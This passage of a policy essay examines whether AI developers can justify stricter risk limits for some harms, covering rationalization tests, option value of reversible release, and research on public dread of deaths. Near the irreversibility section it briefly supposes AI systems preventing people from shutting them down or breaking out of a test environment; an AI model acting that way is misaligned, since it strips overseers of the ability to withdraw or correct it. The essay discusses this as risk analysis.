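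People who favor caution may find a looser limit harder to accept. Someone who wants a strict biological limit because the evidence is thin should accept a less strict one if good evidence later shows that the risk is small. If they instead switch to another argument for the same limit, thin evidence was probably not their reason. Schwitzgebel and Ellis diagnose rationalization in a similar way, by asking whether the person would have kept the conclusion if this justification had not been available.

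### Implying a size

A reason that supports only a "stricter" limit gives no way to choose between one twice as strict and one a thousand times as strict. Whoever picks the number has to base it on something else, which could easily be their own preference.

Some reasons for a stricter limit also indicate how much stricter it should be. US regulators used to cap the risk from each of three dangers in a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure) at 30 in a million, as Koessler and colleagues recount. They later replaced these caps with a single cap of 100 in a million for all three together. The individual caps were stricter because each covered only part of the risk, which implies that they should be about three times stricter than the combined cap.

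Hansson says that harms such as cultural impoverishment and social isolation are virtually impossible to quantify. He also rejects general-purpose prices for risks to life, because what people will pay to save a life depends on the circumstances. He thinks a price can make a moral dilemma look like a simple calculation, and that political bargaining may handle such harms better than expert analysis.

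Failing the test of size therefore doesn't always disqualify a reason. But a developer who sets one limit at 10 expected deaths and another at 1 has implicitly given a death in the second domain ten times the weight. The developer can state a range, such as "between two and five times stricter", and explain what would be wrong with going outside it. If nobody can defend even a rough range, the developer may still use the reason to choose between two otherwise equal options, but not to justify a hundredfold difference. An absolute ban does imply a size, since it allows no expected harm, and its defenders have to accept whatever losses the ban causes.

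### Fixing the reason in advance

Companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they know how large it is. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the limit beforehand can prevent this. Stating the reasons for the limit beforehand can help in the same way. If a developer concludes that cyber harm is easy to repair only after learning that its model exceeds the cyber limit, it could have chosen that argument to fit the result.

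Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), US courts have guarded against rationalization by judging an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time and disregarding any its lawyers supply later.

Experiments on hiring give some support for setting criteria before seeing the options. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes an experiment in which students chose between a man and a woman for police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. On average, the students favored the man whichever quality he had, but less so if they had to say which quality mattered more before seeing the candidates. The original bias did not hold up in a later, larger replication, in which men tended to favor the woman. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, a systematic review, is more encouraging. It found that seven of eight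 interventions that limited people's discretion were effective. In one, grades showed racial disparities under more subjective grading but not when graders used a detailed rubric set in advance. These studies concern individual judgments about people, so they are only indirect evidence about how a company sets safety limits.

Merely demanding an explanation may help less. *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity* reports an experiment in which participants who saw a statement prohibiting discrimination said they relied more on applicants' expertise and less on age, but failed to correct for their age bias. Companies under pressure to justify unequal limits might likewise give better explanations without changing their choices.

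Koessler and colleagues warn that when a company fixes a limit in advance and can no longer adjust it, the company has more incentive to lower its risk estimate instead, which is easy to do when the estimate is uncertain. They suggest using more outside assessors, or asking each assessor about only one step of an attack. An assessor who estimates only the chance of acquiring a pathogen is less able to tell which answer would bring the total risk below the limit.

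A developer may still learn during testing that its reasoning for a limit was wrong, and it should not ignore this. It can revise the limit if it explains why the new reason would have been just as good if the model's results had been different. The explanation would be easier to believe if the revision applied only from the next model onward.

### Interested parties and sincere mistakes

The most obvious objection to these tests is that they don't detect rationalization. Schwitzgebel (2007) says in *What is "Rationalization"?* that people whose goals in reasoning aren't right are still rationalizing, even if their justification is sound. For example, a company that sells security software has a motive to call for a strict cyber limit, but that limit may still be correct. Conversely, the forecaster and the policy maker in the pandemic example were both sincere, yet together they made the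 limit ten times too strict.

The tests apply to the argument, not the motive behind it. Motives are hard to prove, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that a quick accusation of rationalization can itself be a rationalization, because it gives the accuser an excuse to dismiss the other side. Courts sometimes look at motive. In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the government's stated reason seemed contrived, although the court thought the evidence could have justified the question. But the judges had internal emails and testimony, which outsiders rarely have for an AI company's safety policy.

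Self-interest is still a good reason to check an argument's factual claims more carefully. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine a study by an ice cream industry group finding that eating a lot of ice cream adds three years to a person's life. Readers would be right to look hard for flaws, but they would need to find some before calling the study wrong. When a company bases a lenient limit on its own private tests, outsiders have similar grounds to ask for someone independent to repeat them.

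A reason can pass all five tests and still be wrong. Consider a rule that deaths count double in any domain whose name begins with the letter C. No harm estimate takes the first letter into account, the rule covers both cyberattack and CBRN, and it gives an exact number. A developer could adopt it years in advance and stick to it even when that means giving up a lot. The rule is absurd because the first letter of a domain's name has no bearing on how bad a death is, and no test of consistency or timing can show that. Anyone who proposes a stricter limit also has to argue that the feature it relies on matters morally.

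## Does irreversible harm call for a stricter limit?

Irreversibility is one of the most common reasons for setting stricter limits on some AI risks than on others. It has moral appeal because people have to live with damage they can't repair. But the word has several meanings, and a developer can use only one of them to decide how much stricter a limit should be.

### What makes a loss irreversible

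The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. Death is permanent whatever causes it, so its permanence can't justify a stricter limit on biological weapons than on cyberattacks.

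People also call a harm irreversible when it lasts a long time or costs a lot to repair. Sunstein says irreversibility in this sense is just one aspect of how serious the harm is. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, for example, but nobody takes special precautions against it. A harm estimate that covers the whole life of the damage already includes this kind of irreversibility, so tightening the limit for it as well would count it twice.

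Sunstein thinks two other conceptions of irreversibility are more useful. One comes from environmental economics and concerns lost flexibility. If decision-makers don't yet know how bad an outcome would be but expect to find out, they should pay an "irreversibility premium" to keep their choice open. The other comes from environmental ethics and concerns things that are qualitatively unique. A lost species is not interchangeable with a sum of money or with another species. Sunstein doesn't conclude that unique things are infinitely valuable, since people will give up only so much to protect them. He thinks this conception should change how people think about a loss but doesn't dictate a particular policy.

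Among AI risks, uniqueness applies best to a lasting loss of control. A count of deaths leaves out lost freedom, so considering that loss separately is not double counting. But other risks can destroy unique things too. For example, a pandemic that killed every member of a small people would end their language and culture. Unlike lost flexibility, uniqueness doesn't yield a number, so it can at most break a tie between two otherwise equal limits.

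### The value of keeping a choice open

Two 1974 papers introduced the idea. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. They overlook that waiting lets them use what they learn.

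Economists call the value of using that information quasi-option value. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) defines it as the value of waiting to a decision-maker who will act on new information, minus the value of waiting to one who won't.

Suppose a model would yield a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case it causes a loss L in the second period. The developer learns whether the model is harmful after the first period, whether or not it has released it. L is greater than 10, so nobody would want to use a model they knew to be harmful.

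| Choice | First period | Second period | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release permanently | 10 | 10 − 0.1L | 20 − 0.1L |
| Wait, then release only if harmless | 0 | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Release, then withdraw in time if harmful | 10 | 0.9 × 10 | 19 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who compares permanent release only with never releasing will accept any expected loss (0.1L) below 20. But waiting is worth 9, so permanent release is better than waiting only if 20 − 0.1L is more than 9, or the expected loss is below 11. Accounting for lost flexibility therefore makes the limit about 1.8 times as strict.

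If L is 50, the expected loss is 5. A developer who waited and learned nothing would release in the second period, for an expected value of 10 − 5 = 5. A developer who learned would get 9, so the quasi-option value is 4. If the expected loss is 10 or more, a developer who learned nothing would gain nothing by releasing later, so the quasi-option value is the full 9.

The premium disappears if no information will arrive, because waiting would then only lose the first period's benefit. The limit would return to 20. In *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, Treich (2000) makes the same point about investments, that the option to wait is worth nothing unless the investment is irreversible and new information will arrive.

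Waiting for better evaluations justifies a stricter limit on permanent release only if the developer expects them to be fairly good. Suppose tests during the first period catch a share d of harmful models and never raise a false alarm. The limit on expected loss for permanent release is then 1 + 10/d or 20, whichever is lower. Perfect tests give a limit of 11, and tests that catch 80% of harmful models give 13.5. Tests that catch only half give 20, the same as with no tests.

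The premium grows if the model stays useful for much longer than the learning takes. With ten periods of benefit instead of two, and perfect information after the first, permanent release is worth 100 − 0.1L and waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. The limit falls from 100 to 19, making it about five times as strict.

The third row of the table matters most for AI, because developers can often choose a release they can reverse. If both kinds of release bring the same benefits, a permanent release can never be worth more than a reversible one, since the developer could always leave the reversible one running. If permanent release added 2 to the benefit in each period, it would be worth 24 − 0.1L, compared with 19 for reversible release, and it would be the best choice only while the expected loss, 0.1L, was below 5.

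### When learning justifies precaution

Many treaties and laws apply a precautionary principle to irreversible harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes a version based on option value, in which regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later.

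In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the principle to AI. They argue that because delay could have irreversible consequences, states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about its probability. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants proof before acting, but it is much less help in deciding how strict a limit should be. They also rely on the size of the disaster, which is already part of expected harm.

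*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that expecting to learn more about a risk can lead people to be either more or less careful in the meantime. The paper compares two societies that face the same risk from a product whose harm builds up with use, where only one expects scientists to learn more about the danger. Better information lets people adjust later, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to hold back now. But it also makes their future more variable, because they will react strongly to good or bad news, and prudent people prepare for a variable future by consuming less today.

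Gollier and colleagues build on a theorem Larry Epstein proved in 1980. When people consume slightly more today, the best value they can expect from the future changes. Epstein showed that if this change is a concave function of their beliefs about the risk, so that spreading the beliefs out lowers its average, better information reduces consumption today. If the function is convex, better information increases it.

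For small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, Gollier and colleagues turn this into a condition on people's preferences. If v is the value people get from future consumption, more learning justifies more precaution when

−v‴/v″ ≥ 2 × (−v″/v′)

The left side measures prudence, the tendency to save against an uncertain future. The fraction in brackets on the right measures aversion to risk. In the standard case where people are equally averse to a given percentage loss however rich they are, the condition holds only if their relative risk aversion is 1 or less. Published estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100.

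In a numerical example with relative risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of better information cut current consumption from 10 to 4. Consumption fell below 2 when people also couldn't remove the harmful product that had already built up. With relative risk aversion of 2 and no such constraint, the prospect of better information made people consume more.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so precaution may still be right where they are not met. They consider the real exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, accept that irreversibility may be among the effects that support the principle, but they judge that the general advice to keep more flexibility under more uncertainty has a weak economic basis.

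This dispute matters less for publishing a model than for handing work over to AI agents. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds for all-or-nothing choices whatever people's attitude to risk, and publishing is close to all or nothing. Deciding how much work to hand over is more like choosing how much of a suspect product to consume. A developer who wants to slow the handover because more will soon be known also needs an argument about how the harm builds up and how much people dislike risk.

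Where the information comes from also matters. In the example, the developer learns by waiting. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that when society can learn about harms only by using AI, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals them sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also assume that society learns about the risks over time, but find that gradual adoption is best.

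Gans's argument against waiting is a good one, but it does little to justify permanent release. Discovering a harm early is of little use to people who can't do anything about it, and Gans finds that the case for speed is stronger when adoption is reversible. Suppose the developer can learn whether the model in the example is harmful only by letting people use it, and that a pilot with a tenth of the users would be enough. If the developer can end the pilot in time, the pilot is worth 1 + 9 = 10, slightly more than waiting was worth when the developer could learn something by waiting. Gans (2024) similarly recommends small experiments, as well as institutional changes that make AI adoption easier to reverse. But nobody should run such an experiment to find out whether a model helps people make a pandemic virus, since a single success could start a pandemic.

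### Precaution can be irreversible too

Sunstein's main objection to principles about irreversible harm is that every option in a decision can cause such harm. Cutting fossil fuel use may mean relying more on nuclear power, which carries its own lasting risks. In one line of American cases, courts tended to halt projects that threatened the environment, but made an exception for a logging road because halting it would have left diseased trees to infect the surrounding forest.

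Money spent on precaution may also be impossible to recover. Treich gives the example of a project that costs 500, yields 200 immediately, and will later turn out to be worth either 1,000 or nothing, with equal probability. At a 10% discount rate, investing now is worth about 155, while waiting to find out before deciding is worth about 227. Treich is writing about projects such as dams, but the same calculation could apply to an expensive safeguard that might prove unnecessary. Option value would then support delaying the safeguard.

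Withholding an AI model that would have sped up medical research can lead to deaths, which are irreversible. The example already counts the benefit of 10 lost in the first period. If waiting also caused a permanent loss of 5, the value of waiting would fall from 9 to 4, and the limit for permanent release would rise from 11 to 16.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how developers should release AI that both attackers and defenders can use. It compares controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, public release with safeguards, and public release with few restrictions. In the model, public release causes a one-time loss because nobody can recall the copies. Controlled access can also cause a one-time loss, since an attacker might break into the provider, a government might take it over, or many services that depend on it might fail together.

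Commey ran the comparison with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 25.8% of cases when its one-time cost was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7% when it was in the highest quarter. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen. But they show how much the result can change when an analyst considers irreversible losses from controlling access as well as from not controlling it.

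Flexibility isn't always good either. Sunstein notes that people sometimes choose to give it up, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. A company that keeps the right to revise its safety limit can respond to new evidence, but it can also give in when a competitor releases a stronger model. A limit that the company can't easily change protects against this, but it is also hard to correct if it is wrong.

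### Which acts nobody can take back

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can keep using their copies even if the developer later discovers a danger. If the developer instead offers the same model through its own servers, it can add a filter or shut the model down. The model's abilities and the risk domains are the same in both cases, so the irreversibility comes from publishing. This is a reason for a stricter limit on publishing, whether the danger is biological or cyber.

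Commey's model accounts for irreversibility without double counting. It treats ordinary misuse as a yearly loss and adds a one-time loss only for harm that comes from being unable to recall the copies and that the yearly figures leave out. The one-time loss is finite, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Commey's illustrative value for a release with safeguards is 0.38, in arbitrary units, and the discount rate is 35% a year, so a lasting benefit of more than 0.35 × 0.38 ≈ 0.13 a year would outweigh the loss. With all of Commey's illustrative values, early access for defenders followed by public release came out best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards and well ahead of permanent control.

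Access through a company's servers is not completely reversible, because users keep the instructions they have already received and the company may discover misuse too late. If L is 100 and withdrawal prevents only half of the loss, the third option in the example is worth 14 instead of 19, which is still more than the 10 from permanent release or the 9 from waiting. A company may also be reluctant to withdraw a model that millions of customers rely on. Sunstein cites Judge Stephen Breyer's similar observation that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once it is built.

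A theft of weights is as hard to undo as publication, but the developer doesn't choose it. The developer chooses earlier, when it trains a model and decides how securely to store it. Until a theft, it can improve the security or delete the model, so preserving that flexibility is a reason to have strong security before training. The thief's copy is equally permanent whether the model's most dangerous ability is in biology or hacking. Commey notes that if an adversary already has an equivalent model, through theft or otherwise, withholding the original doesn't take away the adversary's ability and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Less sophisticated attackers may still lack access, so theft doesn't automatically justify publication.

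An escaped pathogen comes closest to the popular idea of irreversible harm because it can copy itself and spread without anyone's help. Yet health authorities stopped the 2003 SARS outbreak within months, while the virus that causes COVID-19 still circulates. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* describes reversibility as a matter of degree, so the harm estimate should include how far a pathogen would spread and how long it would persist. Timing may still set biological attacks apart. Someone planning one could get help from a model months before anyone noticed, so a developer might withdraw the model too late more often than with cybercrime, where attackers repeat themselves and leave evidence. The developer can include this difference when estimating how much harm withdrawal would prevent, and the limit then needs no separate adjustment.

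Cyberattacks can cause permanent harm, though they seem more reversible because a software company can patch the flaw that attackers used. The patch prevents further attacks through that flaw on systems that install it, but it doesn't recover stolen medical records or revive patients who died during an outage. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI companies as choosing between cheap, reversible patches and costlier changes that are harder to undo. Reversibility here means that the company can undo its own change, which it can do even after its customers have suffered a permanent loss.

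Patching also takes time, which limits what a delay can achieve. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to put a model to use, and sophisticated attackers take three months to get an equivalent one. Giving defenders a year's exclusive access then puts them ahead of the attackers only 11% of the time.

Lasting loss of control is the case where irreversibility comes from the risk domain itself. The third option in the example is worth 19 only because the developer can withdraw a harmful model. If AI systems could prevent people from shutting them down, the developer would lose this ability just when it was needed. Keeping the weights private and running the model on the company's own servers wouldn't restore it. A developer therefore shouldn't treat internal use of such a model as a reversible trial unless it has good evidence that it could still stop the model. Some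 failures of control are reversible. If a model breaks out of a test environment and engineers shut it down the next day, they have lost little flexibility and may have learned something.

### How much stricter the limit should be

Adding a safety margin because release is irreversible may count the lost flexibility twice, depending on how the original limit was set. In the example, a regulator who set the limit at 20 by comparing release with never releasing left out the value of waiting, and can justifiably lower it to 11. A regulator who compared release with waiting would already have set the limit at 11, so a further margin for irreversibility would count the lost flexibility again. Koessler and colleagues' advice to use larger margins for irreversible harms is sound only in the first case, unless the margin covers some other uncertainty.

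If irreversibility counts as a reason for a stricter limit, it has to count for every act that closes off later choices. A company that refuses to publish a model with dangerous biological knowledge because nobody could recall it should give the same weight to irreversibility when deciding whether to publish a model with dangerous hacking skills. The final limits may still differ if the benefits of publication or the time needed to learn more differ.

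Companies that profit from publishing weights would have to accept a stricter limit than companies that sell access. People who favor caution would have to accept a looser limit on releases that a developer can really withdraw, and give up the premium where waiting longer would produce no new information. Gollier and Treich warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of scientific evidence, and that governments can misuse the precautionary principle for protectionism. A company that sells access to its own models has an obvious interest in warning that a competitor can't take back the weights it publishes. The warning is true, but it doesn't show that the premium should be large enough to forbid publication.

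To work out the premium, a developer needs to estimate the benefits of each kind of release, the probability that the model is harmful, how long learning will take and how reliable the results will be. Nobody knows these precisely for a frontier model, but a developer can still estimate a range for the premium. The example suggests that this range depends on the number of periods of benefit and the reliability of the tests. The limit became nearly twice as strict with two periods of benefit and five times as strict with ten, but no stricter when tests caught only half of the harmful models.

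Before testing a model, a developer can guard against rationalization by stating what it hopes to learn by waiting, how long that should take, and which results would lead it to release the model. Otherwise it could keep citing the prospect of better information indefinitely, as in the delay fallacy Hansson describes. If that time passes and nobody expects to learn more, the developer should remove the premium and decide on the evidence it has.

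## Does public dread call for a stricter limit?

People fear some causes of death much more than others that kill as many people. If the public finds engineered pandemics or a loss of control over AI especially frightening, a government might cite that as a reason to limit them more strictly than cyberattacks. The harm estimate already covers probability and death toll, so the only relevant fear is the part those two don't explain, which is called dread here.

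### Measuring fear

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from accident records which risks Americans accept. He compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. If that ratio were reliable, it would strongly support tight limits on any risk that companies impose on others.

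Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's data and found little support for the ratio. The curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their place on the chart was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen refitted the data, the voluntary and involuntary curves crossed, so no single ratio separates them. Starr had also put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

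More fundamentally, accident records show what people did but not what they knew or wanted. In the 1970s, psychologists in Oregon instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the current risks were too high. They also rated each item on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, and these ratings mostly varied along two dimensions.

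Paul Slovic, one of these psychologists, described the two dimensions in an influential 1987 article that placed 81 hazards on a chart. Hazards score high on the first, "dread risk", if people feel they can't control them, find them frightening, expect them to be fatal or catastrophic, and think the risks and benefits fall on different people. The second, "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. The higher a hazard's dread score, the more people wanted strict regulation.

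Slovic's dread score includes how deadly a hazard is and how many people it could kill at once, as well as how much people dread it. A regulator who tightened limits in proportion to this score would therefore count deaths twice.

### Dread of trains, fires and murder

The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, commissioned research on whether to give dreaded deaths extra weight. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments. In one, people answered questions about their own safety, and in the other they said, as citizens, which deaths society should most want to prevent.

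In the first experiment, researchers from Newcastle University brought together 78 people in small groups. Participants learned the average yearly risk of dying from each of six causes and judged whether their own risk was higher or lower. They then compared pairs of risks without knowing the causes. For each pair, they chose which risk they would increase by 10 in 50 million if they had to increase one, and said how large that increase would have to become before they switched to the other. Later they answered the same questions with the causes named.

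The switching point shows how bad someone thinks one kind of death is compared with another. A person who is indifferent between an extra murder risk of 10 in 50 million and an extra pedestrian risk of 30 in 50 million treats murder as three times as bad. To separate dread from reactions to the numbers themselves, the researchers calculated

dread effect = ratio with the causes named ÷ ratio with the causes unnamed

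If the same person had given a ratio of 1.5 before learning the causes, the dread effect of murder relative to a pedestrian accident would be 2.

Murder came out as the most dreaded cause. The table shows the results for the other causes under the researchers' preferred method, which compares group averages.

| Cause of death | Average yearly risk, per 50 million people | Dread relative to a pedestrian accident |
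|---|---|---|
| Train accident | 40 | 3.5 |
| Fire in a public place | 30 | 2.8 |
| Hazardous production plant | 250 | 1.6 |
| Drowning | 100 | 1.5 |
| Fire at home | 400 | 1.3 |
| Car accident | 1,400 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Accident at home | 2,000 | 1.0 |
| Pedestrian accident | 800 | 1.0 |

The researchers also tried other methods and concluded that people clearly dread murder, train accidents, public fires and drowning. The exact numbers are less trustworthy, because under one alternative method a single extreme answer raised the figure for car accidents from about 1 to more than 2,000.

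Most participants also gave answers that are hard to justify. An extra 10 in 50 million raises a person's total chance of dying by practically the same amount whichever risk it is added to, but only five people answered the unnamed questions on that basis. Fifty-three preferred to add to the smaller risk, often until it was about as large as the other.

This habit may explain why people surveyed in 1998 valued preventing a rail death 0.83 times as much as preventing a road death, even though trains frighten them more. The Newcastle researchers suggested that the rarity of train deaths had offset the dread. In their statistical model, dread made up 98% of the value of preventing a rail death, while the high baseline risk made up most of the value of preventing a road death. The two totals were similar, so the researchers recommended a single value per life for the causes they had studied.

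The model had only five data points. Even if dread and rarity do cancel out, it doesn't follow that either should count. A rare death is no less bad for the person who dies. A regulator who corrected only for people's tendency to neglect rare risks would give rail deaths extra weight, while one who also set dread aside would weight road and rail deaths equally. The two effects also may not cancel out for AI risks. Equal limits therefore need a better defense than the similar totals for road and rail.

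### What people want as citizens

In the companion study, researchers asked 313 people which of two groups of deaths was worse. The groups differed in the number and age of the victims, how much they suffered beforehand and who was to blame. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much worse each feature made a death. Their baseline, set at 1, was the death of a person over 60 who dies within minutes, with quality of life only a bit worse than normal and nobody to blame.

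| Feature of the death | Change in weight |
|---|---|
| Victim under 17 | +0.53 |
| Victim aged 17 to 40 | +0.29 |
| Ill for three to five years beforehand | +0.32 |
| Quality of life much worse than normal beforehand | +0.20 |
| Business or government to blame | +0.35 |
| Other individuals to blame | +0.30 |
| Victim to blame | −0.23 |

In this model, a rail passenger's death counted 1.73 times as much as the death of a car driver of the same age who had caused the accident. The ratio fell to 1.16 if someone else had caused the car accident. Much of the apparent special concern about trains therefore comes from people's views about blame.

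The participants gave surprisingly little weight to the number of deaths. In the version of the model the researchers relied on, badness grew with the number of deaths to the power of 0.3, so 50 deaths were only about 1.6 times as bad as 10 (5^0.3 ≈ 1.6). If we extended the formula to AI disasters, far beyond the numbers in the study, a million deaths would be only about eight times as bad as a thousand. Few people would accept that on reflection. When two groups differed only in the number of deaths, 92% of participants said that 50 deaths were worse than 25. The answers are useful evidence about which features matter to people, but a government shouldn't derive limits directly from them.

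### The extra weight for cancer

The Health and Safety Executive's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values preventing a death at £1,336,800, in 2003 prices, and doubles that figure for cancer. In 2001 the executive said cancer was the only cause of death for which people would pay extra, and said it planned research to check this. *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* (McDonald, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) notes that an early British survey found people willing to pay almost twice as much to prevent cancer deaths as road deaths.

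McDonald and colleagues then interviewed 157 people in Newcastle to test what explains the premium. Participants treated a cancer death as more than nine times as bad as a road death that would happen at the same time, if the cancer would cause a year of illness first. When each death would follow two weeks of illness, the ratio was 0.94, not significantly different from 1, so the word "cancer" made no measurable difference by itself.

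Unlike illness, delay made a death seem less bad to participants, who considered a cancer death in 10 years about as bad as a road death within a year. With both effects included, the modelled value of preventing a cancer death ranged from 0.23 times that of preventing a road death, for a slow cancer with a short final illness, to 3.21 times, for a faster cancer with a long one. The sample was small and the estimates are rough, but they give little support to doubling the value for every cancer.

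*Annexe 4* (2020), a review of 32 articles for the British government, found a similar pattern. People often seem willing to pay more to prevent dreaded deaths, but the difference may disappear after researchers account for baseline risk, delay and illness. The review found stronger evidence that people pay more to protect victims who aren't responsible for the danger. The evidence was mixed on whether they pay more when victims can't control the risk or didn't choose it.

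If people dread a biological weapon because its victims would suffer for weeks, the harm estimate should include that suffering. Tightening the limit because of the dread would then count the suffering twice.

### Concern about AI and dread of it

Opinion polls about AI usually ask how worried or concerned people are about a danger, which isn't enough to measure dread. Someone may be "very concerned" about AI-designed pathogens because an attack seems likely, because it could kill millions, or because that way of dying seems horrifying, and only the last reason is dread. Researchers sometimes blur the distinction too. For example, *Annexe 4* quotes a definition of dread as how worried or nervous people are when asked about a risk.

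An experiment like the Newcastle one could separate dread from concern. Participants would compare two unnamed risks of death, then learn that one comes from an engineered pathogen and the other from a cyberattack on hospitals. Any change in their answers would measure how much more they dread one than the other.

Loss of control would be harder to study this way. The Newcastle researchers could tell participants how many people die in train accidents each year, but there is no comparable record for loss of control. They also asked about a participant's own death, whereas someone who fears losing control of AI may be thinking of humanity's future or of life under machines. Without evidence that separates these concerns, a developer can't use a poll that ranks loss of control above or below cyberattack to decide which limit to tighten.

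### The dispute over following public fear

Slovic argues that the public's idea of risk is in some ways richer than the experts', because it includes matters such as fairness and control. The philosopher Sabine Roeser sees emotions as a way of noticing what is morally important. For example, people who feel indignation can notice through it that a company is endangering others without their consent. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that fears also express cultural values, so a dispute about the danger of guns or nuclear power is partly about how people should live.

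Sunstein objects that strong emotions make people neglect probability, so they picture the worst outcome and demand protection from it even if it is very unlikely. In a 1993 book, Breyer described a vicious circle in which public alarm, reactions in Congress and scientific uncertainty reinforce one another. He wanted a small group of expert officials to set priorities across government agencies. The economist Kip Viscusi warns that regulators who follow mistaken public beliefs save fewer lives than they could.

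The doubled value for cancer shows how this can happen. Suppose a regulator has £15 million and can prevent cancer deaths for £2.5 million each or road deaths for £1.5 million each. The cancer program passes a cost-benefit test because £2.5 million is below the doubled value of about £2.7 million. The road program fails because £1.5 million is above the ordinary value of about £1.3 million. The regulator therefore prevents six deaths instead of ten. An essay published by the Cato Institute adds that very costly safety rules can shorten lives by making people poorer, though the effect depends on how much they reduce living standards.

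The extra weight could still be right, since six deaths after long illnesses might be worse than ten sudden ones. But anyone who defends it has to accept the four additional deaths and explain what benefit to society justifies them. The British government's guidance *Managing risks to the public* recommends wider use of evidence-based values for preventing deaths, to make decisions more consistent. It also supports more research on how those values should differ by context.

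Both sides can accept that people are sometimes wrong about the facts and that moral considerations other than the death toll can matter. They disagree about how often public fear reflects such considerations and how well officials can tell them apart from mistakes. One way to check is to correct the mistake and see whether the objection remains. If people still oppose a risk after learning that it is small, they may be objecting to something other than its probability. They may also be unable to stop imagining the worst, so it helps to ask whether they object to other risks with the same moral features.

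### Fear and disruption as harms

Fear can make people's lives worse even if the disaster never happens. Suppose 20 million people would each pay $2 a year to stop worrying about a model that could help make pathogens. California's law implies a price of about $20 million per death, so their $40 million equals two deaths a year. If the limit is 10 deaths a year or the equivalent, only eight expected deaths are acceptable, which makes the limit on deaths 1.25 times as strict.

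The developer should weigh public fear when setting the limit only if its own actions affect that fear. If people would worry just as much because other companies offer similar models, withholding this one would bring them no relief. Explaining the safeguards might also reassure people with fewer drawbacks than tightening the limit.

The harm done by fear itself can pass the five tests for distinguishing good reasons for unequal limits from rationalizations. A death count omits this harm, researchers can measure it before anyone tests the model, and the measurement implies how far the limits should differ. But consistency requires counting fear in every domain, and mild worry about cybercrime among hundreds of millions of people could do more total harm than terror of an AI takeover among a few thousand. Advocates of caution would also have to accept a looser limit if the fear faded, even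 if it faded because of a company's advertising.

Fear may be fairly easy to change. After the Ladbroke Grove train crash killed 31 people in London in 1999, the value people placed on preventing a rail death rose from 0.83 to 1.00 times the value they placed on preventing a road death. Chilton and colleagues attribute the rise to media coverage and political reactions, and suggest that calmer coverage could reduce dread. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the second survey deliberately included more regular rail users and the Newcastle researchers measured dread only once, years after the crash.

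Disruption after an event is a separate harm. Frightened people may avoid hospitals, stop going to work or lose trust in the institutions that were supposed to protect them. The Health and Safety Executive includes damage to these institutions in its definition of "societal concerns". Deaths from panic after an attack should be counted in the harm estimate, so they are not also a reason to tighten the limit.

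Counting disruption as a harm doesn't always justify a stricter limit on the risk that people dread most. A cyberattack that shut down payment systems could disrupt more lives than a small disease outbreak, even if it killed few people. A developer that counts panic after a biological attack also has to count empty shops and unpaid wages after a cyberattack.

### What dread may reveal about fairness

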